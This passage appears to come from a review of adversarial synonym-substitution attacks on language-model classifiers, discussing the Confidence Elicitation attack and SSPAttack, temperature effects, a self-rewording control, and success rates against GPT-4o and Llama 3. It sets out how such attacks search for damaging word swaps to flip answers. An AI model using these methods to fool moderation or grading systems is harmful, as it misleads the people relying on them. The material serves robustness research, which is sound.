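Random answers can also inflate the success rate. The main experiments kept temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, near zero. When the researchers raised it to 0.7, the confidence attack's success rate rose in all six tests, including from 38.3% to 78.4% for Mistral on AG News. This is probably because the attack can stop at the first wrong answer, so every query gives it another chance of a random error. SSPAttack has to keep getting wrong answers while it restores the original words, and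 its success rate fell in all four tests on SST-2 and AG News. A useful control would be to give the model the unaltered text as many times as the attack queries it and count how often the answer changes.

### Synonyms proposed by the language model itself

*Confidence Elicitation* also tests an attack in which the victim model supplies the substitutes. The attacker tells the model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then has it classify the result, and repeats this up to 20 times. The success rate was between 0.3% and 3.6%.

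This attack doesn't use the victim's answers to choose words, so it also works as a control for ordinary rewording. On SST-2, Llama 3 changed its answer for 2.2% of the sentences it had rewritten itself, compared with 19.7% under the confidence attack. Most of the confidence attack's success therefore seems to depend on searching for damaging words. In PromptBench, by contrast, an ordinary rewording of the instruction caused much of the harm.

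The control is weaker than the 20 attempts suggest, because it in effect compares one rewritten text with dozens of word swaps. At a temperature near zero, the model tends to write the same version each time. Raising the temperature to 0.7 should have given more variety, but the success rate was still no higher than 4.2%. The successful attacks in those tests averaged exactly 3.0 queries, which suggests that nearly all of them worked on the first attempt and later attempts added little.

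For the same reason, the result doesn't show that language models are a poor source of candidate words. To test that, researchers would have to run the same search method on the model's synonyms and on the counter-fitted neighbours.

### GPT-4o and later models

The newest model that *Confidence Elicitation* attacks is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table compares the attack's success rates, in per cent, on GPT-4o and Llama 3 when it could try 20 synonyms per word. The stronger attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them, tries 50 synonyms for each, and can change up to 20 words in a news item.

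| Data | Llama 3, 20 synonyms | GPT-4o, 20 synonyms | GPT-4o, stronger attack | Queries per success, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.9 | 14.6 | 28.4 | 108 |
| AG News | 24.6 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 412 |
| StrategyQA | 60.0 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 40 |

With the same number of synonyms, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o at most about half as often as against Llama 3. The percentages fit samples of about 100 texts, so the 14.8% on AG News corresponds to 13 news items. GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered StrategyQA questions varied from 64% to 68% across the three attacks tested on it, perhaps because it didn't always give the same answer to the same question.

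The stronger attack still flipped more than a quarter of GPT-4o's correct answers on SST-2, but its sentence-similarity limit lets many bad synonyms through. *Confidence Elicitation* measures the quality of the altered texts only with automatic scores, so the share of flips that are real mistakes is unknown.

Papers on attacks often mention large language models but test smaller ones. Enhos and colleagues, for example, begin with the vulnerability of large language models but report their main results on BERT. The 2026 tests of SEP-Attack and LBA included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so success rates against them may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

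The prompts may matter as much as the age of the models. *Confidence Elicitation* prompted its victim models to give only guesses, with no explanation, and Zhu and colleagues say they didn't test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. A model that works through a review before answering might discount the strange phrase "blithely serious heed" and rely on the rest of the sentence. These experiments also used public sets of reviews, news items and questions, so they don't measure how often a substitution would change the decision of a language model that moderates posts or grades essays.
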